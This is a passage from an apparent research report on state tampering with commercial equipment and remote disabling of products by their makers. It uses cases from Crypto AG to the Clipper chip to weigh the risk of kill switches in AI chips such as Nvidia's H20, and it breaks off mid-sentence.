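No outcome of the inquiry is publicly known, so Chinese companies that bought H20s still don't know whether Nvidia's answers satisfied the regulator. Nvidia's sales came under pressure even without a verdict, because Chinese authorities were already sending companies notices that discouraged them from using the H20, according to Bloomberg's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). Chen had expected sales to stay strong. In November 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company would no longer ship China its licensed data-centre products from the Hopper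 generation, which includes the H20, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026).

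## Documented state tampering with commercial equipment

Governments, including the US government, have secretly altered commercial products. Intelligence agencies have done this by controlling the manufacturer, intercepting goods on their way to the buyer, and setting up a fake supplier. No public evidence shows that anyone hid a kill switch in the H20.

### Controlling the manufacturer: Crypto AG

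The Swiss company Crypto AG sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries, including Iran, Argentina, India, Pakistan and the Vatican. The CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought the company in 1970. The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF exposed the arrangement in February 2020, after obtaining both agencies' classified histories of the operation. The Daily Herald reprinted the Post's account as *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*.

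The agencies tampered with the machines' encryption algorithms. An electronic encryption machine scrambles a message by combining it with a long stream of characters, which should look random to anyone without the key. In the mid-1960s an NSA analyst, Peter Jenks, realised that a circuit could produce a stream that looked random but repeated itself often enough for the agency's computers to find the pattern. In 1967 Crypto released an all-electronic model, the H-460, with inner workings designed entirely by the NSA.

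Crypto AG made secure versions of its encryption machines for friendly governments and rigged ones for everyone else. The rigged machines had a weakness that could cut the time needed to break a code from months to seconds. They had no secret login and did not leak their keys, and American agencies still had to intercept the customers' messages. At times in the 1980s, Crypto AG's machines accounted for about 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded.

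The NSA was designing Crypto's machines three years before the agencies bought the company. Its founder, Boris Hagelin, had agreed in 1951 to sell his best models only to countries that the United States approved, and the CIA later paid him to keep to the deal. The agencies then bought him out for about $5.75 million, and a Liechtenstein law firm hid the new owners behind shell companies. A government may therefore be able to influence a manufacturer's designs without owning the company, if the manufacturer is willing to cooperate.

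Only one member of Crypto's new board knew of the CIA's role, and most of the staff believed they were selling secure equipment. From 1979 a Swedish mathematician, Kjell-Ove Widman, passed the agencies' designs to Crypto's engineers as his own advice. According to the BND history, the weaknesses had to be "undetectable by usual statistical tests" and easy to explain away as mistakes.

Some of the company's engineers noticed the weaknesses in its machines. In 1977 the chief executive fired one of them, Peter Frutiger, after the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syria's diplomatic messages. Frutiger had apparently fixed the Syrian machines on his own initiative. Two other engineers later worked out that they could break one model by comparing 100 characters of encrypted text with the original. One of them, Mengia Caflisch, designed an algorithm so strong that the NSA worried it would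 be unable to read the messages. The factory had built 50 machines with it before executives found out, and the company sold those to banks to keep them away from foreign governments.

Customers also became suspicious, with little effect. Argentina concluded that its Crypto machines had helped Britain in the 1982 Falklands War, but Widman flew to Buenos Aires and convinced officials that their main model was unbreakable. In 1992 Iran arrested a Crypto salesman, Hans Bühler, who knew nothing about the rigging, and held him for nine months. After he came home and told reporters of his own suspicions, at least six countries cancelled or suspended their contracts, but Iran resumed buying almost immediately.

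Switzerland also had a chance to expose the operation. A parliamentary inquiry, GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), found that Crypto's former head of research had told the Swiss federal police about the rigging in 1977. Military communications specialists took until 1982 to obtain a suitable machine from a neighbouring country. Its circuits did not match the manual, but the specialists could neither prove nor rule out tampering. In 1993 Swiss foreign intelligence learned who owned Crypto. It told the police, who were investigating Bühler's claims, that it had no sign of foreign agencies behind the company. It later used the weaknesses to read other countries' messages itself. According to Swissinfo, the current government ministers heard of the affair only in autumn 2019.

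The evidence is unusually strong for a secret operation. The CIA history comes from people with an interest in celebrating their success, and the Swiss inquiry found errors in its details about Switzerland. But GPDel had no doubt that the document was authentic, and the Swiss intelligence service's own files confirm both the foreign ownership and the weak machines. The end of the operation is less clear because the CIA history stops in the mid-1990s. The BND agreed in September 1993 to sell its share, and Crypto Museum dates the CIA's sole ownership from June 1994. Current and former officials told the Post that the CIA sold the company's assets in 2018, 48 years after the purchase.

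Crypto may not have been the only such company. In 2007, Swiss officials gave the parliamentary delegation a fact sheet stating that many makers of encryption equipment built weaknesses into products for certain customers, and that US and allied intelligence agencies were behind the practice.

### Intercepting goods in transit

Interdiction means intercepting goods in transit to alter them before delivery, which an agency can do without the manufacturer's help. The NSA's *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), an article for the agency's own staff, describes the process. The NSA and its partners intercepted shipments of servers and routers and took them to a secret location. Staff there opened the boxes, installed "beacon implants" in the equipment, repacked it and sent it on to the customer. The implant later contacted the NSA and gave it access to the customer's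 network.

The Intercept's *Everybody Does It*, a review of documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, describes how the NSA tampered with equipment that the state-run Syrian Telecommunications Establishment had ordered for the country's internet backbone. After several months, one of the beacons planted in the equipment made contact. The NSA found that it could reach the company's mobile network as well as the backbone, and began collecting records of whom subscribers called, when they called and where they were. A 2013 NSA presentation describes another success, in which the agency intercepted a Chinese manufacturer's equipment meant for a classified internet phone network.

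The public learned of the practice in May 2014, when the journalist Glenn Greenwald published the 2010 article in a book. Photographs with the article showed NSA employees opening a Cisco box, according to Schneier on Security's *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception* (2015), and Cisco's chief executive complained to President Obama. Cisco told customers in its *Customer Recommendations* that it did not work with any government to weaken its products, and that the published material gave no details of specific Cisco products or of how the implants worked. Cisco later shipped some equipment to false addresses so that the NSA could not tell who had ordered it.

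The article is strong evidence, since the NSA was describing its own work to its own employees. It does not suggest that Cisco took part. How often the agency did this is unknown. An NSA presentation from 2007 already mentions physical interdiction, so the practice lasted at least six years. In the same presentation, the NSA wrote that it used such operations against "isolated or complex networks", and a cautious owner of AI chips might build an isolated network.

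American intelligence files also describe tampering by allies. According to one file, France's foreign intelligence service began supplying computers and fax machines to Senegal's security services in 2002, and within two years could read everything that passed through them. This account is weaker evidence because its source had only indirect access.

### Posing as a supplier: the pagers in Lebanon

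On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers exploded across Lebanon, most of them after beeping as if a message had arrived. They belonged to Hezbollah, the Iran-backed armed group, which had switched to pagers because Israel was listening to its mobile phones. Walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The two attacks killed 39 people and wounded more than 3,400, according to Lebanese officials cited in DW's *Israel's PM acknowledges approval of Hezbollah pager attack* (2024).

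Dawn's *How Israel's bulky pager caught Hezbollah unaware* (2024), which carries a Reuters investigation, reports that the bomb was in the pager's battery, with a thin, six-gram sheet of plastic explosive between two cells and a strip of highly flammable material as the detonator. Neither the explosive nor the detonator contained metal, so X-rays did not reveal them. Hezbollah put the pagers through airport security scanners when they arrived in February and found nothing. It later noticed that the batteries ran down too quickly, but it was still handing out pagers a few hours before the attack.

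Israeli agents obtained a licence to use the name of Gold Apollo, a well-known Taiwanese brand, for a pager of their own design. Neither the pager nor its battery was on the market, so the agents created web shops and promotional pages for Hezbollah's purchasing staff to find. Gold Apollo's chairman said he knew nothing of the plot.

Two former officers of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency, said in CBS News' *Israel's spy agency, Mossad, spent years orchestrating Hezbollah walkie-talkie, pager plots* that Mossad had manufactured the pagers itself and worked through shell companies, including one in Hungary. It hired a saleswoman whom Hezbollah already trusted and who did not know her real employer. The advertising also attracted other customers, whom the agents put off by quoting high prices.

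Mossad began developing the pagers in 2022, about two years before it used them. Hezbollah bought more than 16,000 of the walkie-talkies, and according to the former officers they lay dormant for ten years. A hidden function can evidently remain in a device through a decade of ordinary ownership if nothing triggers it.

Nobody seriously disputes the main facts. Reuters examined photographs of a dismantled battery, and the Israeli prime minister's office confirmed in November 2024 that he had approved the operation. The smaller details are less reliable because most come from anonymous sources. For example, a person familiar with Hezbollah's internal investigation said the seller kept lowering the price, while one of the former Mossad officers said the first batch was free.

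### Trackers in shipments of AI servers

In the closest known case to AI chips, US authorities hid location trackers in some shipments of AI servers that they thought smugglers might divert to China. Reuters reported this on 13 August 2025, two weeks after China summoned Nvidia. Maritime Professional's *Uncle Sam is Watching* (2025) contains the full report.

Agents usually hid the trackers in the packaging of Dell and Super Micro servers that contained Nvidia or AMD chips. In one 2024 case, two people said, a shipment of Dell servers had large trackers on the boxes, smaller ones in the packaging and some inside the servers. Even the trackers inside the servers were separate devices that a person could find and remove, and no source described one inside a chip. The trackers showed where the goods went, and nothing in the report suggests that they could read data or stop a GPU.

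American agents have used such trackers for decades. In 1985 customs officers with a search warrant intercepted a crate from Hughes Aircraft at a Houston airport and put a tracker in it. Today the export-control agency BIS is typically involved, sometimes with the FBI or Homeland Security investigators. Agents may get a judge's warrant, which makes the evidence easier to use in court, or rely on administrative approval. The manufacturer may consent or may know nothing about it. Dell said it was not aware of any such programme, while Super Micro and Nvidia declined to comment. Nusca (2025), in *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments*, thought the companies were as likely as not to be unaware.

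Two people with direct knowledge of agents placing trackers in servers described the tactic to Reuters, and five others in the server supply chain knew of it. One person had seen pictures and videos of resellers removing trackers. This is good evidence, though all the sources are unnamed and Reuters could not find out how often agents did this. Court papers in a smuggling case quote a message telling a defendant to check a set of servers for trackers "carefully", which proves only that smugglers expected to find them.

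The report offers limited support for China's complaint about the H20. It gives Chinese buyers a documented reason to believe that US agencies will secretly interfere with shipments of AI hardware. But it also shows that the agencies used a separate device to track the chips, which they would have needed less if the chips could already report their location to Washington.

### Allegations without public proof

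In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese military operatives had added tiny chips to server motherboards made in China for Supermicro, an American company. The chips supposedly connected to the management controller and gave Chinese spies access to servers at more than 30 American companies, including Apple and Amazon. Bloomberg relied on 17 unnamed sources.

Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied Bloomberg's report of malicious chips on motherboards, and the US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies. Supermicro said an outside audit had found no malicious chips. Two experts whom Bloomberg had quoted by name also said publicly that they were sceptical. In *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story* (Schneier on Security, 2018), Schneier called the attack plausible but did not believe it had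 happened. He argued that a photograph of a malicious chip would have appeared if someone had put them on motherboards in large numbers, and that there were easier ways to get into a network.

Bloomberg stood by its story and later published a longer one. According to Schneier on Security's *Chinese Supply-Chain Attack on Computer Systems*, 14 former law-enforcement and intelligence officials said that Supermicro's products had been under federal scrutiny for much of a decade, and that the FBI had begun monitoring some of the company's workers around 2012. An investigation shows that officials were worried, but not what they found. The lack of a photograph of an altered board is still the best reason for doubt, because a large-scale attack would have left such boards with many customers.

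The claim about Chinese solar equipment is newer and vaguer. Inverters connect solar panels to the electricity grid, and manufacturers can update many of them remotely. Utilities usually put them behind firewalls to prevent direct communication with China. In May 2025, Reuters' *Rogue communication devices found in Chinese solar power inverters* reported that US experts had found undocumented communication equipment in some inverters. One source said that batteries from several Chinese suppliers also contained undocumented devices, including cellular radios. Such a radio could let someone bypass the firewall.

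pv magazine's *Hidden devices found in Chinese-made inverters in the US, reports Reuters* points out that the report rested on two unnamed sources, who did not disclose how many devices the experts had examined. Schneier on Security's *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters* (2025) dismissed the article as "short on fact and long on innuendo". An undocumented radio may have an innocent explanation, for example if a manufacturer uses the same circuit board in several products and describes only the functions each customer has ordered. The possible harm is still serious. DW quotes an estimate that control of about 10 gigawatts would be enough to cause major disruption to Europe's grid, but also reports no known case in which anyone used Chinese inverters to shut down part of it.

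### Possible access and proven use

The table separates three things that people often conflate when arguing about tampering, which are a state's ability to gain access to a product, actual alteration of the product, and use of that alteration. It includes the H20 for comparison.

| Case | Did the state have a way in? | Has anyone shown an alteration? | Has anyone shown its use? |
|---|---|---|---|
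| Crypto AG | Yes, through the founder and then as owner | Yes, in CIA and Swiss records | Yes, over decades |
| NSA interdiction | Yes, by intercepting shipments | Yes, in the NSA's own account | Yes, in Syria |
| Pagers | Yes, as the manufacturer | Yes, in photographs of a battery | Yes |
| Trackers with AI servers | Yes, by intercepting shipments | Witnesses described added trackers, but no altered chip | Not in a named case |
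| Supermicro boards | Plausibly, through Chinese factories | No public example | No |
| Inverter radios | Plausibly, through Chinese manufacturers | Unnamed sources described radios of unknown purpose | No |
| Nvidia's H20 | Plausibly, through pressure on Nvidia | No | No |

The Intercept found a 2012 page on an internal American intelligence wiki that listed some start-up firmware from AMI, which also supplies management-controller software, as "currently compromised". That might mean that Chinese hackers had altered the firmware, or only that American spies knew of a flaw in it. AMI replied that the document concerned systems older than its current security measures. Another page on the wiki listed the GPU among the parts of a computer where someone could hide an implant, because it was "well positioned to scan the computer's screen". A data-centre GPU normally has no screen to scan, and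 the page does not report that anyone had tried to hide an implant in a GPU.

The lack of proven cases is hard to interpret. US intelligence agencies admitted in a secret 2009 report that they lacked the access and technology to detect supply-chain tampering reliably, so a private company could miss it too. But tampering is more likely to be discovered when it affects more products. A change to one shipment might never be found, whereas any laboratory in the world could buy and examine a popular chip that had a circuit hidden in every unit. Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told The Intercept that tampering at the design or manufacturing stage is "highly risky for the attacker" and that spies have less risky options.

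### What a buyer can infer

Governments have altered commercial equipment for intelligence or military advantage, and AI chips are valuable enough to give them a motive to do the same again. No public case proves that any government has put a backdoor or kill switch in an AI chip, so buyers should treat tampering as a risk to guard against rather than an established fact about Nvidia's products.

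The Crypto case is the most worrying for anyone who must trust a chip designer, because a list of the company's shareholders would not have revealed its cooperation with the NSA. But Crypto had only about 180 employees in the late 1960s, and its own engineers kept finding the flaws. Nvidia has tens of thousands of employees, and many outside researchers study its products. A secret change to its standard firmware would therefore be harder to hide for decades, though a small team could prepare a special version for one customer.

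Tampering in transit threatens the rest of the server more than the GPU. An agency that intercepted a shipment could not install its own GPU firmware without Nvidia's signing key or a way around the signature check. It might find it easier to tamper with the network card or the management controller. Buyers who use brokers are more exposed because they know less about who has handled the equipment. Smugglers' customers are the most exposed because US agents are already looking for their shipments.

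Mossad's pagers give some support to the Chinese argument that a product made for one market is a convenient place for a hidden switch. But Mossad controlled who bought the pagers, while Nvidia sold the H20 to many companies. Mossad also sold the pagers through a front company, which, unlike Nvidia, had no future sales to protect.

Inspection on delivery works best for finding added objects. Chinese resellers found trackers by opening servers. Hezbollah's scanners missed the explosive in its pagers, which was designed to get past them, and the Swiss specialists could not tell whether the machine they examined was rigged. The Crypto and NSA operations became public mainly through leaked documents, and the pager operation became public through the attack.

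All three operations also needed a signal to pass between the equipment and the outside world. Crypto's customers transmitted their own badly encrypted messages, the NSA's beacon had to call back, and the pagers exploded after receiving a message. Disconnecting a data centre from outside networks would block most methods of this kind, but not a radio the owner had failed to find.

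## Products disabled remotely by their makers

If a product depends on its maker's servers, software or technicians, the maker can disable it after the sale without a secret implant. Since 2022, owners of harvesters, trains and solar inverters have reported that their equipment was disabled this way, and an oil refiner lost its office email. In several of these cases, the maker denies responsibility.

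### Harvesters stolen from Melitopol

In spring 2022, Russian troops occupying the Ukrainian city of Melitopol took 27 farm machines, worth almost $5 million, from Agrotek, a John Deere dealer. GPS equipment on the machines showed that some had travelled more than 700 miles to Chechnya. There the thieves found they could not start the combine harvesters because someone had locked them remotely, according to Farmers Weekly's *Farm machinery stolen by Russian troops remotely disabled*.

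Farm Equipment, a trade publication, reports that Agrotek locked the harvesters, while Farmers Weekly does not name who did. Both relied on a CNN report that quoted one unnamed Ukrainian businessman, so the story is plausible but thinly sourced. He also said that the looters had found consultants in Russia who were trying to bypass the lock, and that the looters could still make some money by selling the harvesters for parts.

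This remote shut-off is the easiest to defend because it helped the rightful owner against a thief. But the same command would also stop a harvester that a farmer had paid for, so a buyer still has to trust whoever can send the command.

### Trains that stopped in rival workshops

In 2022, several Impuls trains belonging to Lower Silesian Railways, a Polish operator, would not start. The operator had hired an independent workshop, SPS, to maintain them instead of the manufacturer, Newag. Newag blamed a "safety system", but 20,000 pages of documentation did not mention one, according to RailTarget, a railway news site. SPS faced a penalty of several thousand zloty a day and hired Dragon Sector, a group of Polish hackers. The hackers got the first train running just before the operator could have cancelled SPS's contract.

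Dragon Sector looked for the cause and found the GPS coordinates of Polish train workshops in the onboard software. If a train spent a certain number of days at an independent workshop, the software stopped it from running, according to 404 Media's *Polish hackers repaired trains the manufacturer artificially bricked*. Some trains allegedly locked up after travelling a million kilometres. Railway Supply reports that Dragon Sector said it was confident Newag had done this deliberately. Poland's computer emergency response team considered the findings trustworthy.

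Newag denies programming the locks and calls the allegations slander. It also demanded that operators take the repaired trains out of service, arguing that hacking might have made them unsafe. The company later offered operators a free licence for the control software so they could return to the version they originally bought, according to Rollingstock World's *Newag to make control system licence for Impuls trains open source*.

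The evidence that the trains contained location-based locks is strong, because the hackers found specific code and used their findings to restart trains. Newag's safety argument is weaker. Woźniak's *Newag admits* reports that the company sued SPS and Dragon Sector's experts for almost six million zloty (about €1.4 million) for copyright infringement, but acknowledged that the hackers had not modified the software.

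The conditions for locking these trains were already in their software, so no one had to send a command, and disconnecting a train from outside networks would not have helped. SPS also had no way to tell at first that the trains were locked, and could easily have lost the contract for what looked like poor workmanship.

### Solar inverters outside their sales territory

On 15 November 2024, inverters made by the Chinese company Deye reportedly shut down in the United States. BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan* describes the incident and includes a correction that Sol-Ark-branded inverters were not affected. Sol-Ark is an American company whose products contain Deye's hardware and software. According to the Rossmann Group wiki, a consumer-rights site, Deye had an exclusive agreement with a US distributor and disabled internet-connected inverters that it thought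 had entered the country unofficially. Some legally purchased units stopped too, also according to the wiki.

Deye disputes this. It told heise online's *Photovoltaics* that only "a few inverters have displayed a pop-up message", all of them in the United States, and that it had not controlled any remotely. It added that its contracts bar distributors from selling products in the United States without UL certification, an American safety mark.

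A rival manufacturer, EG4 Electronics (2024), said that homeowners' inverters had stopped working and displayed messages that referred to exclusivity agreements. EG4 stood to gain customers, so its statement is not neutral. But a technical fault would be unlikely to produce a message about sales territory. If the messages appeared only on American units, as Deye says, either the inverters or Deye's servers must have been able to identify those units.

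The reported restrictions came from contracts between Deye and its distributors, which the homeowners had not signed. A homeowner could have bought an inverter and learned about the territorial limit only when the message appeared.

### Microsoft accounts at a refinery and a court

Nayara Energy runs a large oil refinery in India. The European Union sanctioned the company on 18 July 2025, mainly because the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13% of it, according to WorldECR (2025), a trade-law publication. Microsoft then suspended its services to Nayara. Employees lost Outlook email and Teams messaging, and the company temporarily switched to Rediff, an Indian email provider, as Outlook Business reports in *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*.

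Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, calling the suspension "abrupt and unilateral" and saying Microsoft was denying it access to its own data and to products with "fully paid-up licences", according to The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025). The court issued a notice to Microsoft on 28 July. Microsoft restored the services at 10 a.m. on 30 July, before the hearing, according to Rediff (2025). Nayara said the court had disposed of the case in its favour, but Thyagarajan, in *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*, reports that the company withdrew its petition. The court therefore did not decide whether Microsoft had been entitled to suspend the services.

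Losing email was disruptive but did not stop the refinery. The refinery did reduce its output during this period, but that was because it lacked storage for its fuel and shipowners wanted to end their contracts, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025).

An American company cut off an Indian customer because of a European decision. A buyer of American technology may therefore have to consider other governments that can pressure the supplier, as well as the US government.

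Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, lost access to his Microsoft email account after President Trump sanctioned him in February 2025. The Associated Press reported in May that Microsoft had blocked the account and that Khan had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, replied that the company had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, according to Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC*.

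Both statements can be true, since Microsoft could have kept serving the court while a court official lost his account. The disagreement is over who disconnected him. Satariano and Smialek (2025) reported in the New York Times that Microsoft had suspended the account in consultation with the court. Microsoft has since told a British parliamentary committee that the court decided on user access, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*. Even if Microsoft is right, the court was responding to US sanctions that restricted what an American supplier could do for Khan.

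### Machines that a maker could stop

Some makers reportedly have a similar power but have not used it. Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported in May 2024 that the Dutch company ASML could remotely disable its most advanced chipmaking machines in Taiwan if China invaded. These machines also need frequent servicing, so ASML could eventually stop them by withholding engineers and spare parts.

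In 2025 Ruter, Oslo's public transport authority, tested a Chinese Yutong bus and a Dutch one inside a mountain, where outside signals could not interfere. It found that Yutong could reach the battery and power control system over the mobile network to install updates and diagnose faults. In theory, Yutong could use this access to stop the bus, though Ruter did not find that Yutong had ever done so. An operator could cut the connection by removing the SIM card.

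### The speed limit on Starshield

Starshield is the military version of SpaceX's satellite internet service, Starlink. In mid-October 2026, its terminals on Ukrainian drones and vehicles began losing their connection when they moved too fast. Troops had no warning and had to cancel missions, according to The Record's *Ukraine says Elon Musk's Starshield service restored after restrictions disrupted drone missions*. Cook (2026) reports in *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* that the terminals soon worked again at up to 160 km/h, only half the previous speed of some of Ukraine's most-used drones.

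Two US officials and a Western official said the order came from inside the White House, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026). At the time, Washington was pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian refineries. A senior US official said the president had never made such a request, which leaves open whether someone else in the White House did. SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, said only the US military or the president could decide on limits.

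Ukraine's satellite links returned to full speed on 24 October. Musk then said that SpaceX had "simply enforced our terms" (Zoria, 2026, *Full speed returned to Ukraine's satellite links on Saturday morning*). He accused Ukraine of using the civilian Starlink service for drone strikes, which Ukrainian officials dispute in Scripps News' *Ukraine disputes Elon Musk's claim that its military violated Starlink's terms* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that Musk had personally ordered the Starshield slowdown.

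In November, Ukraine said the limit was back, this time at 161 km/h. SpaceX replied, "There has been no change" (Altman, 2026, *Ukraine Says Starshield Disruptions Are Back As U.S. Negotiators Meet With Putin*). According to Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, SpaceX blamed "some kind of technical issue". Two US senators asked the company to explain by 30 November who had authorised any limits (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. Senators Urge SpaceX to Preserve Records on Ukraine Starshield Limits*). The matter was still in dispute on 2 December, when *Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?* (Vivdych, 2026) reported that NATO could not tell who was responsible.

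The cutoff speed of 161 km/h equals 100 mph, and a fault would be unlikely to cut connections at such a round figure. This makes the Ukrainian claim of a deliberate setting more convincing than the technical explanation, but it does not show who chose the limit. An owner whose AI chips slowed down could likewise have good evidence of a limit but no way to prove who had imposed it.

### How the shut-offs compare

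| Case | Channel | Who decided | Advance notice | What stopped | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melitopol harvesters, 2022 | Remote lock | The dealer, by one account | None | The harvesters would not start | Looters sought a way round the lock |
| Newag trains, 2022 | Conditions in the onboard software | Newag, according to Dragon Sector; Newag denies it | None | The trains would not run | Dragon Sector unlocked them |
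| Deye inverters, 2024 | Internet connection, by critics' accounts | Deye, by critics' accounts; Deye denies it | None known | Home power equipment; Deye admits only to messages | Owners had to contact their dealers |
| Nayara, 2025 | Cloud accounts | Microsoft, after EU sanctions | None, according to Nayara | Email, messaging and access to data | Microsoft restored service after Nayara sued |
| Court prosecutor, 2025 | Cloud account | Microsoft or the court, after US sanctions | Unclear | One official's email | He moved to a Swiss provider |
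| Starshield, 2026 | Limit on moving terminals | The White House or Musk, by conflicting accounts | None | Connections above about 160 km/h | Full speed returned, then Ukraine reported a new limit |

Nayara's case is the only one in which it is clear who made the decision, and the only one in which a customer quickly got its service back by going to court. Going to court was easier because Nayara could sue Microsoft's Indian subsidiary.

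### What could reach an offline chip

A GPU doesn't need a login to do ordinary work. If Nvidia closed a customer's account, the customer could lose technical help, some downloads and its Fleet Intelligence dashboard, but its chips would keep computing. A company that rents GPUs from a cloud provider is much more exposed, because the provider can close its account, as Microsoft closed Nayara's. The company would then immediately lose the computing power and any data stored there.

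Nvidia's virtual GPU software, which lets several virtual machines share one GPU, already has to obtain a licence from a licence server. Without one, it runs normally for about 20 minutes and then slows down. Customers can host the licence server themselves, so an isolated data centre can use the software until its subscription ends. After that, the owner could still use the GPU without this software. An operating licence enforced by the chip itself would remove that option.

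A chip maker would find it harder to copy Newag's alleged location locks, because GPUs have no satellite receiver. A lock based on use would be easier to copy, and could trigger after a set number of running hours instead of a million kilometres. Keeping the GPUs off outside networks would not protect the owner from a lock already in the firmware at purchase.

Software updates can later add new conditions for disabling a product. Yutong can send an update to a bus over the mobile network, whereas the owner of an isolated GPU has to install updates themselves. Trying an update on a few machines first would reveal an immediate slowdown, but not a condition set to take effect a year later.

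### Withholding repairs and support

A maker can also withhold repairs, spare parts and support, and this affects even a chip that never connects to anything. Meta published failure figures for the 16,384 H100s on which it trained its Llama 3 model. In 54 days, faulty GPUs and GPU memory caused 220 unexpected interruptions. Scaled up to a year, that is:

yearly failure rate = 220 ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 9%

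At that rate, an owner who could not replace failed GPUs would lose about a quarter of their GPUs in three years. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because a restart or minor repair can fix some of these faults. The owner could also keep spares or move working GPUs between servers.

Independent repairers weaken this form of pressure further. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small companies in Shenzhen, China, were repairing advanced Nvidia GPUs, including models the United States had banned from export to China. One company repaired up to 500 GPUs a month. ASML's customers have no comparable alternative, because its most advanced machines are far more complex and no other company makes them.

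Software support is harder to replace, since only Nvidia can sign new firmware. Without updates, security holes would remain unfixed, and newer AI software might eventually require a driver that Nvidia would not supply. But the owner would have months or years to prepare, whereas Nayara had to find another email provider within days. Withholding support is therefore a weak threat for a government that wants concessions quickly. It is more useful against a customer deciding whether to build its next data centre around the same supplier.

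This leverage also requires no special feature in the chip, so it would remain even if a law banned kill switches or an inspection found no backdoor.

### Theft, sanctions and safety

Theft is the best justification for a remote shut-off, but it applies to fewer AI chips than the Melitopol case might suggest. Agrotek still owned its harvesters and wanted them locked. A company holding a smuggled GPU has usually paid for it, perhaps through several brokers, and may not know that the export was illegal. Disabling the chip would enforce export law rather than protect an owner from a thief. A disabled GPU might also still be useful for spare parts, as the businessman said of the harvesters.

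A supplier that keeps serving a sanctioned customer risks heavy penalties, so it may have little choice but to stop. But Microsoft restored Nayara's services within days, while the sanctions were still in force and the company was still in discussions with the EU, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of*. The complete cut-off therefore probably went further than the law required. A supplier that is unsure of its obligations has reason to cut off too much, because a mistake mostly harms the customer.

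Safety can justify an immediate shutdown if a product is about to cause a fire or a crash. A missing certificate is less urgent because it does not show that a particular inverter is dangerous, and a household may depend on that inverter for heat in November. If Deye was worried about uncertified equipment, it could have warned owners and given them time to replace it.

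## The Clipper chip and key escrow in the 1990s

In April 1993, the US government announced the Clipper chip, an encryption chip with a built-in way for the police to listen in. The government was open about this feature, whereas a Polish railway learned of the locks in its trains only when the trains stopped. Hardly anyone outside the government bought the chip. Nvidia cites Clipper as a warning against controls in AI chips, but only some of Clipper's problems would apply to them.

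The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) described a "voluntary program" to put the Clipper chip into small devices that attach to an ordinary telephone and scramble its calls. The government would keep a key to every chip, split between two agencies. To obtain both parts, the police would need legal authority for a wiretap. Storing copies of decryption keys with third parties so that a government can obtain them is called key escrow. The government began putting the policy into effect in February 1994 with the White House's *Statement of the Press Secretary* (1994).

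The announcement was partly a reaction to one product. In 1992 AT&T had introduced a telephone encryption device that used DES, the existing federal encryption standard, and gave the police no way to listen in. According to Blaze's *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011), the NSA hurriedly drew up an alternative, and AT&T agreed to switch to it in return for a large government order. The cipher used in the alternative was older, since the *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994), published by the US standards agency NIST, refers to an NSA report on it from May 1991.

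### A call, step by step

Clipper used a cipher called Skipjack, which the NSA designed and kept secret so that nobody could build a compatible device without the escrow feature. Skipjack keys were 80 bits long, compared with 56 for DES. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so trying every Skipjack key would take 2^24, or about 17 million, times as many attempts.

The fullest description of the system comes from two insiders, Denning and Smid, in *Key Escrowing Today*. Miles Smid managed the escrow programme at NIST, and Dorothy Denning was one of five outside experts whom the government invited to review it. Before a chip went into a product, technicians gave it a serial number, a secret unit key of its own and a "family key" that all the chips shared. A call then went as follows:

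1. The caller pressed a button, and the two devices agreed on a new secret key for that call, the session key.
2. Each chip encrypted the session key with its own unit key and put the result into a 128-bit message called the Law Enforcement Access Field.
3. Each device sent its access field to the other. The receiving chip checked the field and refused to decrypt anything until it had a valid one.
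4. The devices turned speech into digital data, and the chips encrypted and decrypted it with the session key.

| Part of the access field | Length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Device number | 32 bits | Tells agents which chip's key to request |
| Encrypted session key | 80 bits | Unlocks the call for anyone who has that chip's unit key |
| Checksum | 16 bits | Lets the receiving chip check that nobody has altered the field |

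The chip then encrypted all 128 bits with the family key, so an ordinary eavesdropper could not even read the device number.

Agents with a wiretap order would feed the intercepted call into a special computer, which would use the family key to decrypt the field and display the device number. They would send that number and a statement of their legal authority to the two escrow agents, NIST and a division of the Treasury Department. A government lawyer also had to confirm the wiretap. Officers from each escrow agent would then bring that agent's half of the unit key to the listening site on a disk. The computer would combine the halves, recover the session key and decrypt both sides of the conversation.

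Neither half of the unit key was useful without the other. The computer that programmed the chips picked one half at random. It made the other by comparing that half with the unit key, writing 0 where the bits matched and 1 where they differed. For a four-bit key of 1011 and a random half of 0110, the other half is 1101. Comparing the two halves in the same way recovers the key, 1011.

The split did not limit what agents could do once they had the whole key. A wiretap order expires, but the chip's unit key never changed, so agents could use it to decrypt every call the device had ever made or would make. One industry organisation raised this when NIST asked for comments on the plan. NIST replied in *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) that the chip's initial design had no technical control to stop agents from using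 the key after their authority ended. It left the matter to administrative procedures, which told agents to erase the key at that point.

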